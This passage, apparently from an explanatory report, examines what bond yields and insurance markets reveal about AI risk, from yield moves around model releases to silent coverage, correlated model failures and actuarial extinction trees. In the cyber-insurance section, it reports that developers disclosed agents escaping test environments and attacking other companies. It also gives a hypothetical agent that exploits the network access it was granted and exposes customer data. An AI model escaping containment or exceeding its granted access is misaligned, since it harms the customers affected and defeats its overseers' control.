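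The rise has more ordinary explanations. Reuters columnist Mike Dolan blames part of it on the oil shock from the war with Iran, and a larger part on the cost of building data centres. He cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that companies will invest $7.6 trillion in AI over five years. Companies that borrow for this compete with other borrowers for savings, which raises real rates even if no investor expects 30% growth or the end of the world. The level of rates is therefore no longer good evidence of whether investors expect transformative AI.

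### Yields around the release of new models

One way to separate AI's effect on bonds from other influences is to look at how they move around AI news. Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, did this for major releases by Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The latest version, from July 2026, covers 30 release dates between November 2022 and December 2025.

Bond yields fell around AI model releases, although they should rise if AI progress makes investors expect either great wealth or extinction. The average decline from six weeks before a release to six weeks after it was more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities. Yields began to fall two or three weeks before the release, possibly because outside experts often try new models early.

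Andrews and Farboodi tested whether this could be chance by drawing 5,000 sets of random dates, matched to the number of releases in each calendar year, and measuring how yields moved around them. After allowing for the number of bonds tested, random dates would produce a result as extreme as the real one about 4% of the time in a window of three weeks on either side, and about 13% of the time with six weeks. The six-week result is not statistically significant. The longer windows also overlap heavily, because more than half of the releases were in 2025.

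They then divided the releases using forecasts from the prediction website Metaculus. The forecast date for general AI moved closer around 17 releases, which suggests they were good news for AI progress, and further away around the other 13. Yields fell clearly around the good-news releases, and the drop remained significant in both windows. The changes around the disappointing releases were small and could easily have been chance. The pattern held when any single release was excluded, including the pair of models released days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, but excluding certain sets of two or three made it insignificant.

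Oddly, disappointing releases did not raise yields. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that these releases weren't really bad news. Even around those 13 dates, Metaculus forecasters became slightly more confident on average that AI would reach human-level intelligence before 2040.

*Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates*, from the bond manager PIMCO, finds something similar with a different method. It adds up the changes in a measure of real rates five to ten years ahead on the 43 days when significant AI models came out. The measure fell by about one percentage point in total on those days but rose by about one point over the whole period, so it must have risen by about two points on all other days combined. AI news may therefore have been lowering real rates while something stronger raised them.

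### What the decline could mean for extinction

Andrews and Farboodi use a simple model, close to the formula above, to infer which changes in investors' beliefs could explain the decline. They look at real rates for the period from 10 to 20 years ahead and find almost no sign that changes in uncertainty played a part. The remaining explanations are that investors lowered their forecast of yearly consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points per release, assuming a risk aversion of 2, or that they lowered their yearly probability of an extreme outcome by 0.098 percentage points. A mixture of the two would also fit.

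The "extreme outcome" may be extinction or such abundance that money no longer matters. A bond is worthless to its owner in either case, so both outcomes have the same effect in the model. The 0.098 points therefore don't establish a fall in the market's p(doom).

The total decline over 30 releases, 2.93 percentage points a year, also looks too large. At the end of 2022, long real rates were only about 1.6%. If 2.93 points of that had been compensation for extinction or abundance, the rest of the formula would have had to total about −1.3%, which would require a great deal of precautionary saving. The probability could instead have risen between releases and dropped again at each one, but it is hard to see why investors would keep changing their minds that way.

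Andrews and Farboodi test whether extreme outcomes could fully explain how bond prices moved around model releases. Suppose an ordinary bond and an inflation-linked bond mature on the same day, and would sell for $60 and $75 if nobody feared extinction. A 10% chance of extinction before that day lowers the prices to $54 and $67.50. Both bonds lose a tenth of their value, so the first still costs 80% as much as the second. If only the chance of extinction or abundance had changed around the releases, this ratio would have stayed the same. But at longer maturities, ordinary bonds rose relative to inflation-linked ones, so investors must also have changed their minds about something else, perhaps future inflation.

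The paper's findings have been interpreted in different ways. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, summarised the first version, which covered only 2023 and 2024, and answered the title's question with "No". The 2026 version finds the same fall in yields but concludes that investors may well take the possibility of transformative AI seriously, because news about AI moves the price of bonds that have no direct connection with it.

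### Other reasons for yields to fall

Several economists have proposed ways that good news about AI could lower interest rates even if no one becomes less worried about extinction or less hopeful about growth.

Caleb Maresca of New York University built a model in which AI automates most work and mainly benefits people who own shares. Growth rises from 2% to 11% a year while the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026). This can happen if the people whose saving sets the price of safe bonds are not the ones getting rich. If workers expect their consumption to shrink by 0.5% a year as AI takes over their jobs, and they have impatience of 1% and risk aversion of 2, the formula gives a rate of 1% − 2 × 0.5%, or zero, however fast the rest of the economy grows.

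Chow and colleagues had considered inequality in their 2023 post and thought it a minor problem. The richest investors have the most influence on prices, so if a small group expected to become very rich, they would borrow against their future wealth and push rates up. The disagreement is largely about whether those people could and would borrow enough. Someone who expects to own a valuable AI company in ten years may not find a bank that will lend against it today.

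Ricardo Caballero's explanation also involves inequality, but it doesn't require workers to become poorer. Wealthy households save a larger fraction of what they have. If AI makes their stocks more valuable, they will want to put some of the gain into safe assets such as government bonds, and that demand lowers yields.

Howard Kung, Hanno Lustig and James Paron suggest instead that AI makes US government debt safer. Faster growth would bring in more tax, so investors would worry less about being repaid and accept a lower yield. Andrews and Farboodi tested this using the prices of credit default swaps, which are insurance against a government default. The prices showed no strong pattern around model releases, which counts against the idea. But the swaps they used cover only five years, and a government in trouble might let inflation erode its debts instead of defaulting.

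PIMCO finds the last explanation plausible, along with the simpler one that people who fear losing their jobs save more. It estimates that about half the fall in long yields around releases came from a lower term premium, the extra return investors want for holding long-term bonds. PIMCO sells bond funds, so it has a commercial interest in its conclusion that AI may be good for bonds, but its measurements agree with those of the academics Andrews and Farboodi.

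These theories weaken the link between yields and growth much more than the link between yields and extinction. In every type of model that Chow and colleagues examined, a higher chance of extinction raised the real rate, unless neither consumers nor traders could foresee it. A falling yield could still include an extinction premium if workers' fear for their wages lowered rates by more than the fear of extinction raised them.

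### Why traders cannot correct the price

Economists usually trust market prices because people who spot an error can make money by trading against it. If investors underestimated hurricane risk, for example, a trader could bet against catastrophe bonds and profit when storms hit. After enough storms, money would move from careless traders to careful ones, and prices would become more accurate.

A trader can't profit from being right about the risk of extinction. Suppose she thinks there is a 2% chance each year that humanity will die out, while everyone else thinks there is none. The 30-year real yield is 3%, and she thinks it should be about 5%. If she bets against the bonds and humanity survives, they pay in full and she gains nothing from having judged the odds correctly. If humanity dies out, she can't collect. Whenever investors compare their results, the ones who ignored the danger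 will have done at least as well as she did.

A trader who fears extinction from AI could profit by betting against bonds, but, like a short seller of shares, she needs other investors to come to share her fear while there is still time to spend the money. Chow and colleagues estimated in 2023 that, if investors were wrong about AI, such traders could make at least $1 trillion in the US government bond market alone. A 30-year inflation-linked bond that makes one payment at the end loses about a third of its price if its yield jumps from 1.6% to 3%. Yields have risen by about that much since 2022, so a bet against such bonds could have paid well, even if the rise had nothing to do with extinction.

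Her other option is to borrow and spend. If she borrows $100,000 for 30 years at a real rate of 3%, she will owe about $243,000 in today's money, but she thinks there is a 45% chance that nobody will be alive to collect it. By her own estimates this is a good deal. However, banks will lend her only what they think she can repay, so she cannot affect the price of government bonds by herself. And because she spends what she borrows, she doesn't build up capital as a hurricane trader does with each successful trade.

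A large share of all savers would have to agree with her before yields moved much. Many of the biggest owners of long bonds hold them for other reasons. A pension fund that has promised payments in 2055 may buy a bond that matures that year to cover them, whether or not its managers have an opinion on AI. In September 2026 the US Treasury tried to buy back up to $6 billion of long-term debt and received too few offers. Kotok suspects that the holders had matched the bonds to their long-term obligations and didn't want to sell.

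### Yields as a market p(doom)

To infer p(doom) from a bond yield, an investor has to know every other term in the formula. If the 30-year real yield is 3%, impatience is 1%, risk aversion is 1 and precautionary saving is ignored, expected growth of 2% implies a zero chance of extinction. Expected growth of 1% implies a chance of 1% a year, or 26% over 30 years. Economists regularly disagree about long-run growth by a percentage point.

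The p(doom)s that most researchers give are also too small to detect in the data. A 5% risk, the median answer in the AI Impacts survey, would add about 0.05 percentage points to real yields if it were spread evenly over a century. By comparison, the ten-year real yield rose by 0.18 points in the week to 2 December.

Yields are more useful for testing extreme views. If investors generally believed that AI had a 90% chance of killing everyone within ten years, the ten-year real rate would be more than 20 percentage points higher, and no plausible combination of the other terms could offset that. So most savers almost certainly do not act on such a belief. This is only weak evidence that the belief is wrong, because savers who underestimate the danger lose no money to those who don't.

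If long real yields suddenly rose by several percentage points with no change in growth forecasts, borrowing or central bank policy, that would be a reason to think investors had begun to fear extinction. Steady or falling yields would be much harder to interpret, since investors who expected a disaster but hoped to survive it would buy bonds, pushing yields down.

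## How insurers and actuaries treat AI risk today

Insurers have never priced most of the AI risk they carry. *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, by Trout and colleagues, concludes that as of March 2026 more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was silent coverage, in policies that neither name AI nor exclude it. (AI agents are systems that plan and act with little human supervision, for example by moving money or changing software.) The exposure is mostly in cyber, general liability and professional liability insurance, and in policies that protect company directors from lawsuits.

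The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an AI insurance firm, led the report and stands to gain if businesses decide they need separate AI cover. Other contributors work for insurers, universities, OpenAI and Anthropic, but only Trout vouches for all of the report's claims.

### How silent coverage builds up

In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot described a refund policy that did not exist, and the airline had to honour it. A company whose chatbot makes a similar mistake might claim on liability insurance with wording that predates chatbots. The sums at stake are growing. A Minnesota solar company lost tens of millions of dollars in contracts because of false statements in Google's AI search results, and sued Google in 2025. Americans filed about 800 consumer lawsuits over AI that year, up 140% from 2024.

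Insurers find it hard to learn from losses caused by AI. One AI error may lead to a cyber claim and another to a professional liability claim, and if nobody marks them as AI claims, the insurer can't count them or estimate how often they occur. American insurers had the same problem with terrorism losses before 2001.

Trout and colleagues suspect that underwriters underestimate the danger. Nearly half of those surveyed in the Lloyd's market thought their customers managed AI risk adequately, but in another survey only one in five businesses had a mature system for governing autonomous agents. The gap is probably smaller than it looks, because "adequate" is a lower standard than "mature" and underwriters may have turned away the worst-run businesses.

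### Exclusions in liability and cyber insurance

Insurers have started to exclude AI risks from some policies. The Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, filed optional clauses, effective January 2026, that exclude generative AI from general liability cover. WR Berkley, Cincinnati Financial and Philadelphia Insurance also filed exclusions. Trout and colleagues report that regulators have approved more than 80% of such exclusions. Approval only allows an insurer to use an exclusion, so the approval rate does not measure how many customers have lost cover.

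The standard clause applies to any system that learns from data and can create content, so it treats a program that drafts letters the same as an agent that trades shares. An insurer can use the clause to exclude both, but would need to distinguish between them to price them.

Cyber insurers are mostly clarifying how existing cover applies to AI rather than excluding it, according to Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026). The article reported in August that insurers including MSIG, QBE and Beazley were reviewing their policy wording. QBE's global head of cyber called AI "a risk amplifier, not a fundamentally new cyber risk". Trout and colleagues, four of whom work for QBE, disagree. They point out that an attacker can manipulate an agent with ordinary sentences, and that a developer can change every copy of an agent at once, which no employer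 can do with its staff. The disagreement matters for pricing because an insurer can start from its cyber claims and raise the price if AI only amplifies existing cyber risk, but those claims are a poor guide if the risk is new.

Some losses from AI don't fit the usual policy wording. For example, a company might give an agent access to its network to repair security flaws, and the agent might instead exploit one and expose customers' data. Most cyber policies require a security event such as a break-in, but in this case there is no hacker and the company granted the access itself. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have disclosed that their agents escaped from test environments and attacked other companies, though no damage was reported.

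Some insurers were also discussing exclusions for events in which one AI model causes losses at many organisations. In late November, *Zurich warns separate AI systems can fail together* (Cueto, 2026) still cited the August reporting to describe the cyber market. So at the end of 2026, a business may find that its general liability policy excludes an AI loss that its cyber policy covers, or that neither policy clearly covers it.

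### Dedicated policies and how to price them

A few insurers, including Armilla, Munich Re and AXA XL, sell cover specifically for AI risks such as false output, models that perform worse than promised, and intellectual property infringement. Trout and colleagues say standalone AI policies have limits of at most $50 million and are expensive and often narrow. They think large companies could buy cover worth billions by 2030, but only if insurers share data and agree on standards.

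The Geneva Association (2025), a group of insurers, surveyed 600 people involved in buying corporate insurance. More than 90% wanted cover for generative AI, and over two thirds would pay at least 10% more in premiums for it. An extra 10% may not buy much cover. A firm that pays $200,000 a year for insurance would pay another $20,000. That would cover the expected cost of a $10 million claim only if such claims came no more than once in 500 years.

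Insurers usually begin with small limits and raise them as claims data accumulate. This is harder with AI because the data go out of date quickly. Trout and colleagues cite research showing that the length of task an agent can complete alone doubles about every four months. At that rate, it would grow eightfold during a one-year policy.

The number of AI incidents is also growing more slowly than AI use. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company estimates that recorded incidents doubled each year from 2023 to 2025 while usage grew 4.5-fold each year. Incidents per use therefore fell by about 80% over the two years, but the total number of incidents quadrupled. An insurer that based its premiums on a customer's revenue could have collected the same amount despite that increase. Trout and colleagues warn that these data are too noisy for strong conclusions.

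They propose using tests of each AI system to supplement the claims record. Suppose a company's agent handles a million customer conversations a year, and tests find a serious error in one of every 10,000. If one error in 20 leads to a claim, and the average claim is $30,000, the expected annual loss is:

1,000,000 × 1/10,000 × 1/20 × $30,000 = $150,000

The insurer can repeat the tests whenever the developer updates the model, without waiting for claims. The resulting estimate starts from a measured frequency, unlike most p(doom) estimates. But tests of ordinary conversations don't measure the chance of a rare failure that affects thousands of companies on the same day.

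### Accumulation through shared models

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supply more than 80% of the enterprise market for the large models that other companies build AI products on. An insurer with customers in many countries and industries may therefore depend on the reliability of three models.

Suppose an insurer has 1,200 customers, 400 on each of three models. Each customer has a 1% chance a year of an AI failure that costs the insurer $1 million. The expected annual loss is about $12 million whether customers fail independently or all those on the same model fail together, but the 1-in-200 loss is much larger if they fail together.

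| How failures occur | Expected annual loss | 1-in-200 loss |
|---|---|---|
| Each customer's system fails separately | $12 million | About $22 million |
| Each model fails separately, affecting all its customers | $12 million | $400 million |
| Half the risk comes from a weakness that all three models share | About $12 million | $1.2 billion |

If the insurer held capital equal to its 1-in-200 loss and investors wanted 8% a year on it, the capital would cost less than $2 million a year in the first case and $96 million in the last. The premium would depend much more on whether failures happen together than on how often one customer's system fails.

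The last row shows the danger that researchers from Zurich Insurance Group and the University of St. Gallen described in a report on 23 November 2026. They distinguish concentration, where many companies rely on the same provider, from correlation, where different systems fail in similar ways. Business Quarter's *Shared AI weaknesses threaten business resilience* (2026) explains that products from separate suppliers may run on the same underlying model or cloud service. Even products that don't may have learned from similar data and make the same bad decisions. Because this can happen without any system going offline, the insurer might notice the pattern only after claims arrive from apparently unrelated companies.

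A backup provider therefore offers less protection than it seems to. If two models each have a 1% chance of failing in a year and fail independently, the chance that both fail is 1 in 10,000. If half of each model's risk comes from a shared weakness, as in the last row, the chance is about 1 in 200, so the backup halves the risk instead of cutting it by 99%. Nuclear engineers had the same problem with pairs of pumps.

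The Zurich research draws on 50 interviews, 36 of them with Zurich's own executives. It does not show how large the shared part is, because it does not measure how often AI systems fail together or what that would cost. Some evidence suggests that models differ substantially. Trout and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers tried to extract copyrighted text from several companies' models and got very different results. Many developers keep another provider's model ready as a backup, and companies have so far patched widely shared flaws before they caused a major loss.

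An AI model can also increase an insurer's risk even if none of the insurer's customers use it. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could find and exploit unknown security flaws in every major operating system and browser. Anthropic first gave access to organisations that needed to repair their systems. If attackers had obtained the model before those organisations did, the risk on nearly every cyber policy could have risen at once.

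Hurricane insurers can limit their exposure to a single storm by selling fewer policies on one coast. Insurance Business' *Gallagher Re identifies systemic risk from AI model failures* notes that AI failures lack such clear geographic boundaries. In separate research, Lockton Re and Armilla also warn of "inherent correlation across seemingly diverse portfolios", according to Asia Insurance Review.

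For now, Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers exclude losses caused by failures at the model provider. This would be hard to enforce because, when an agent sends money to the wrong account, nobody can tell without detailed logs whether the model made an error or the customer set up the agent badly. The exclusion would also remove coverage for the losses that customers are least able to prevent.

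Insurers and policyholders could also disagree about how many events have occurred. If a chatbot gives 1,000 people the same bad advice and each loses $20,000, the total is $20 million. Under a policy with a $50,000 deductible for each event, the insurer owes nothing if the losses count as 1,000 events and $19.95 million if they count as one. Insurers and courts had a similar argument over whether the attacks on the Twin Towers were one event or two.

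### What "catastrophic" means to each group

Insurers and AI researchers can agree that AI poses a "catastrophic risk" while thinking of losses that differ enormously.

| Term | Who uses it | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Insurers | Losses from some hundreds of millions of dollars |
| Societal-scale | Trout and colleagues | Losses above $50 billion |
| Catastrophe | The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament | More than 10% of humanity dies within five years |
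| Existential catastrophe | Carlsmith | Roughly, the loss of most of the value humanity's future could have had |

The word "existential" is just as ambiguous. Intelligent Insurer's *AI poses existential risk for enterprise organisations* attributes that warning to AXA XL, but the risk is to a company's survival, not humanity's.

Trout and colleagues chose $50 billion as roughly the threshold above which private insurers will provide almost no cover. They expect some cover for smaller disasters, such as a repeat of the faulty software update that disabled about 8.5 million devices in 2024 and cost the United States tens of billions of dollars. They put American losses from COVID-19 at about $20 trillion, 400 times that threshold. An insurer could therefore have a good model of "catastrophic" AI risk that doesn't extend to losses on the scale of the pandemic, which itself killed far less than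 a tenth of humanity.

The Zurich researchers sort risks into four zones by how well people understand them and how far losses could spread. The first contains limited losses with clear causes, which existing products can in principle cover. The second contains losses that also have clear causes but could hit many companies. In the third, it is hard to explain the error or say who is liable, and in the fourth, nobody can determine the causes or scale in advance. A permanent loss of control over AI would belong in the fourth zone, but so would some disasters that most people would survive.

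### Why an exclusion is weak evidence about extinction

Nobody can insure against human extinction, because nobody would be left to pay or receive a claim. An underwriter has this reason not to sell the cover whether they put the yearly chance of extinction at one in a million or one in ten.

Belief in a risk of human extinction could make some insurance cheaper. Suppose a life insurer expects to pay $900 a year per policy if humanity survives. With a 1% chance of extinction that year, its expected payments fall to $891, because it will pay no claims if everyone dies. The insurer therefore loses no money by ignoring p(doom).

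Exclusions for smaller AI losses are also poor evidence of how likely those losses are. Cyber insurers exclude war because it could cause too many claims at once, whether or not they expect a war soon. An insurer may exclude AI for the same reason, or because it doesn't know how courts will assign blame. A missing exclusion isn't reassuring either, because silent coverage arises when insurers haven't considered the risk.

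The Zurich researchers suggest watching for higher premiums, lower limits, more exclusions and stricter documentation requirements as possible early signs that a risk is becoming uninsurable. AI insurance already has low limits and a growing number of exclusions. But new kinds of insurance often start with low limits, so a fall in the current $50 million maximum would be a clearer warning.

Insurers might still reduce the risk of extinction indirectly. Trout and colleagues suggest covering smaller disasters with related causes. An insurer that would lose $50 million if an agent escaped its developer's control has a reason to demand better monitoring, which might also stop a more dangerous agent later.

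### Two actuaries on extinction

Two British actuaries, Matthew Byrne of the insurer NFU Mutual and Hazel Davis of the insurer Sabre, tried to apply actuarial methods directly to extinction in *AI: X-Risk*, a talk for the Institute and Faculty of Actuaries on 2 May 2024. They spoke for themselves, not for their employers.

Byrne and Davis drew a tree that first divides the future into extinction and survival. Each branch then splits by whether the outcome comes about actively or passively, and whether AI or people lead it. The four routes to extinction are an AI dictatorship that wipes people out, a human who deliberately seeks extinction, a request to an AI that turns out to be self-defeating, and AI tools with which people destroy themselves. On the survival side, people learn to align or control AI, limit research, or simply coexist with AI.

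They labelled the probabilities on their timeline "for illustration", and the order of the branches is a good reason to treat the numbers only as illustrations. The tree first splits into extinction or survival, so an actuary has to estimate the chance of extinction before using it. The later branches only divide that chance among the scenarios.

An alternative tree in the talk's appendix branches first on whether a technological singularity occurs, meaning that AI rapidly surpasses human intelligence, then on whether people manage to control or align AI, and ends in extinction or survival. With invented numbers, a 50% chance of a singularity, a 30% chance of then failing at both control and alignment, and a 20% chance that this failure causes extinction multiply to 3%. The 50% chance of no singularity, multiplied by a 20% chance of failing to control AI and a 1% chance that people then destroy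 themselves with it, adds another 0.1%. Like Carlsmith's steps, this tree produces an estimate of the chance of extinction, but each number still needs a source.

In their talk, Byrne and Davis used familiar sources, showing results from the AI Impacts survey and forecasts from Metaculus. Metaculus users thought existential risk depended strongly on when AGI arrives.

| AGI arrives | Existential risk, according to Metaculus |
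|---|---|
| 2024 | 74% |
| 2025–2029 | 60% |
| 2030–2039 | 30% |
| 2040–2059 | 18% |
| 2060–2099 | 6% |

Metaculus users then expected AGI in the early 2030s, which corresponds to 30%, three times the 10% median that the talk took from one AI Impacts question. The talk also cited a survey of AI engineers, whose most common answer was 25% to 49%, but that survey did not define "doom" or specify a time horizon.

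Byrne and Davis also drew similar trees for climate change and meteor strikes, so that people could compare the dangers within one framework. The comparison helps identify where each risk could be reduced, but it doesn't justify trusting the three probabilities equally, because astronomers can count small asteroids and there is no similar record for AI.

### Whether new kinds of cover would produce better estimates

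Trout and colleagues consider several ways to cover AI losses too large for ordinary insurers. Each would also create financial reasons to study the risk, though the resulting prices might be weak evidence of its probability.

One proposal is a mutual insurer owned by the leading AI developers. If Anthropic and OpenAI had to help pay for each other's accidents, each would have a reason to examine how the other tests its models. AI companies now keep near misses to themselves, but the mutual could collect reports of them, as the nuclear industry does.

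An AI mutual's premiums would be less informative, as Chernick and colleagues found with the nuclear mutuals. Its own record would also be limited evidence. If five developers went ten years without a catastrophe, those 50 company-years would rule out, with 95% confidence, only a rate above about 1 in 17 per company per year. The members would also share an interest in telling regulators that the risk is low.

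Catastrophe bonds would bring in investors with no such interest. Some researchers hope the price of an AI bond would combine what many investors know about the danger. Trout and colleagues doubt this would work well, because AI developers know far more than investors, and someone would still have to model the risk before selling the bond. Catastrophe bonds provide only about 0.5% of cyber cover.

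Even if an AI bond were actively traded, its spread would give only a rough estimate of the expected loss, as with hurricane bonds. If the spread were 8% and investors wanted between two and five times the expected loss, the expected loss could be anywhere from 1.6% to 4%. Changes in the spread might be more useful. If it rose sharply after an AI incident while spreads on hurricane bonds stayed the same, investors would probably have become more worried about AI disasters, though not necessarily about extinction.

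Trout and colleagues look to governments to cover the largest losses, citing the layers of private, industry and public money behind American nuclear plants. Politicians can set the terms of a state backstop by law, without an accurate probability. A backstop may give insurers less reason to study the losses that taxpayers would cover, but a government can require information in return. Trout and colleagues want mandatory reports of severe AI incidents, and suggest that the US Treasury include an AI-enabled attack scenario in its yearly terrorism exercise. Both would improve estimates of frequency or cost without depending on a market price.

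The legal scholar Gabriel Weil, one of the report's contributors, favours larger punitive damages for near misses, so that developers pay for the disasters they risked as well as the harm they caused. For example, if an AI system did $10 million of damage and a court found that the same incident had a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion, the court could add the expected loss from the larger disaster, $1 billion, to the award.

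This would make a developer, or its insurer, pay for the risk of a harm that could bankrupt everyone liable for it. It could apply to extinction, since the payment comes while people are still alive. But the court would have to estimate the probability of the harm, and the damages would be $1 billion if it chose 1 in 1,000 but $10 million if it chose 1 in 100,000. Insurers would have to predict the court's estimate, and the court would probably have to ask AI researchers for theirs.
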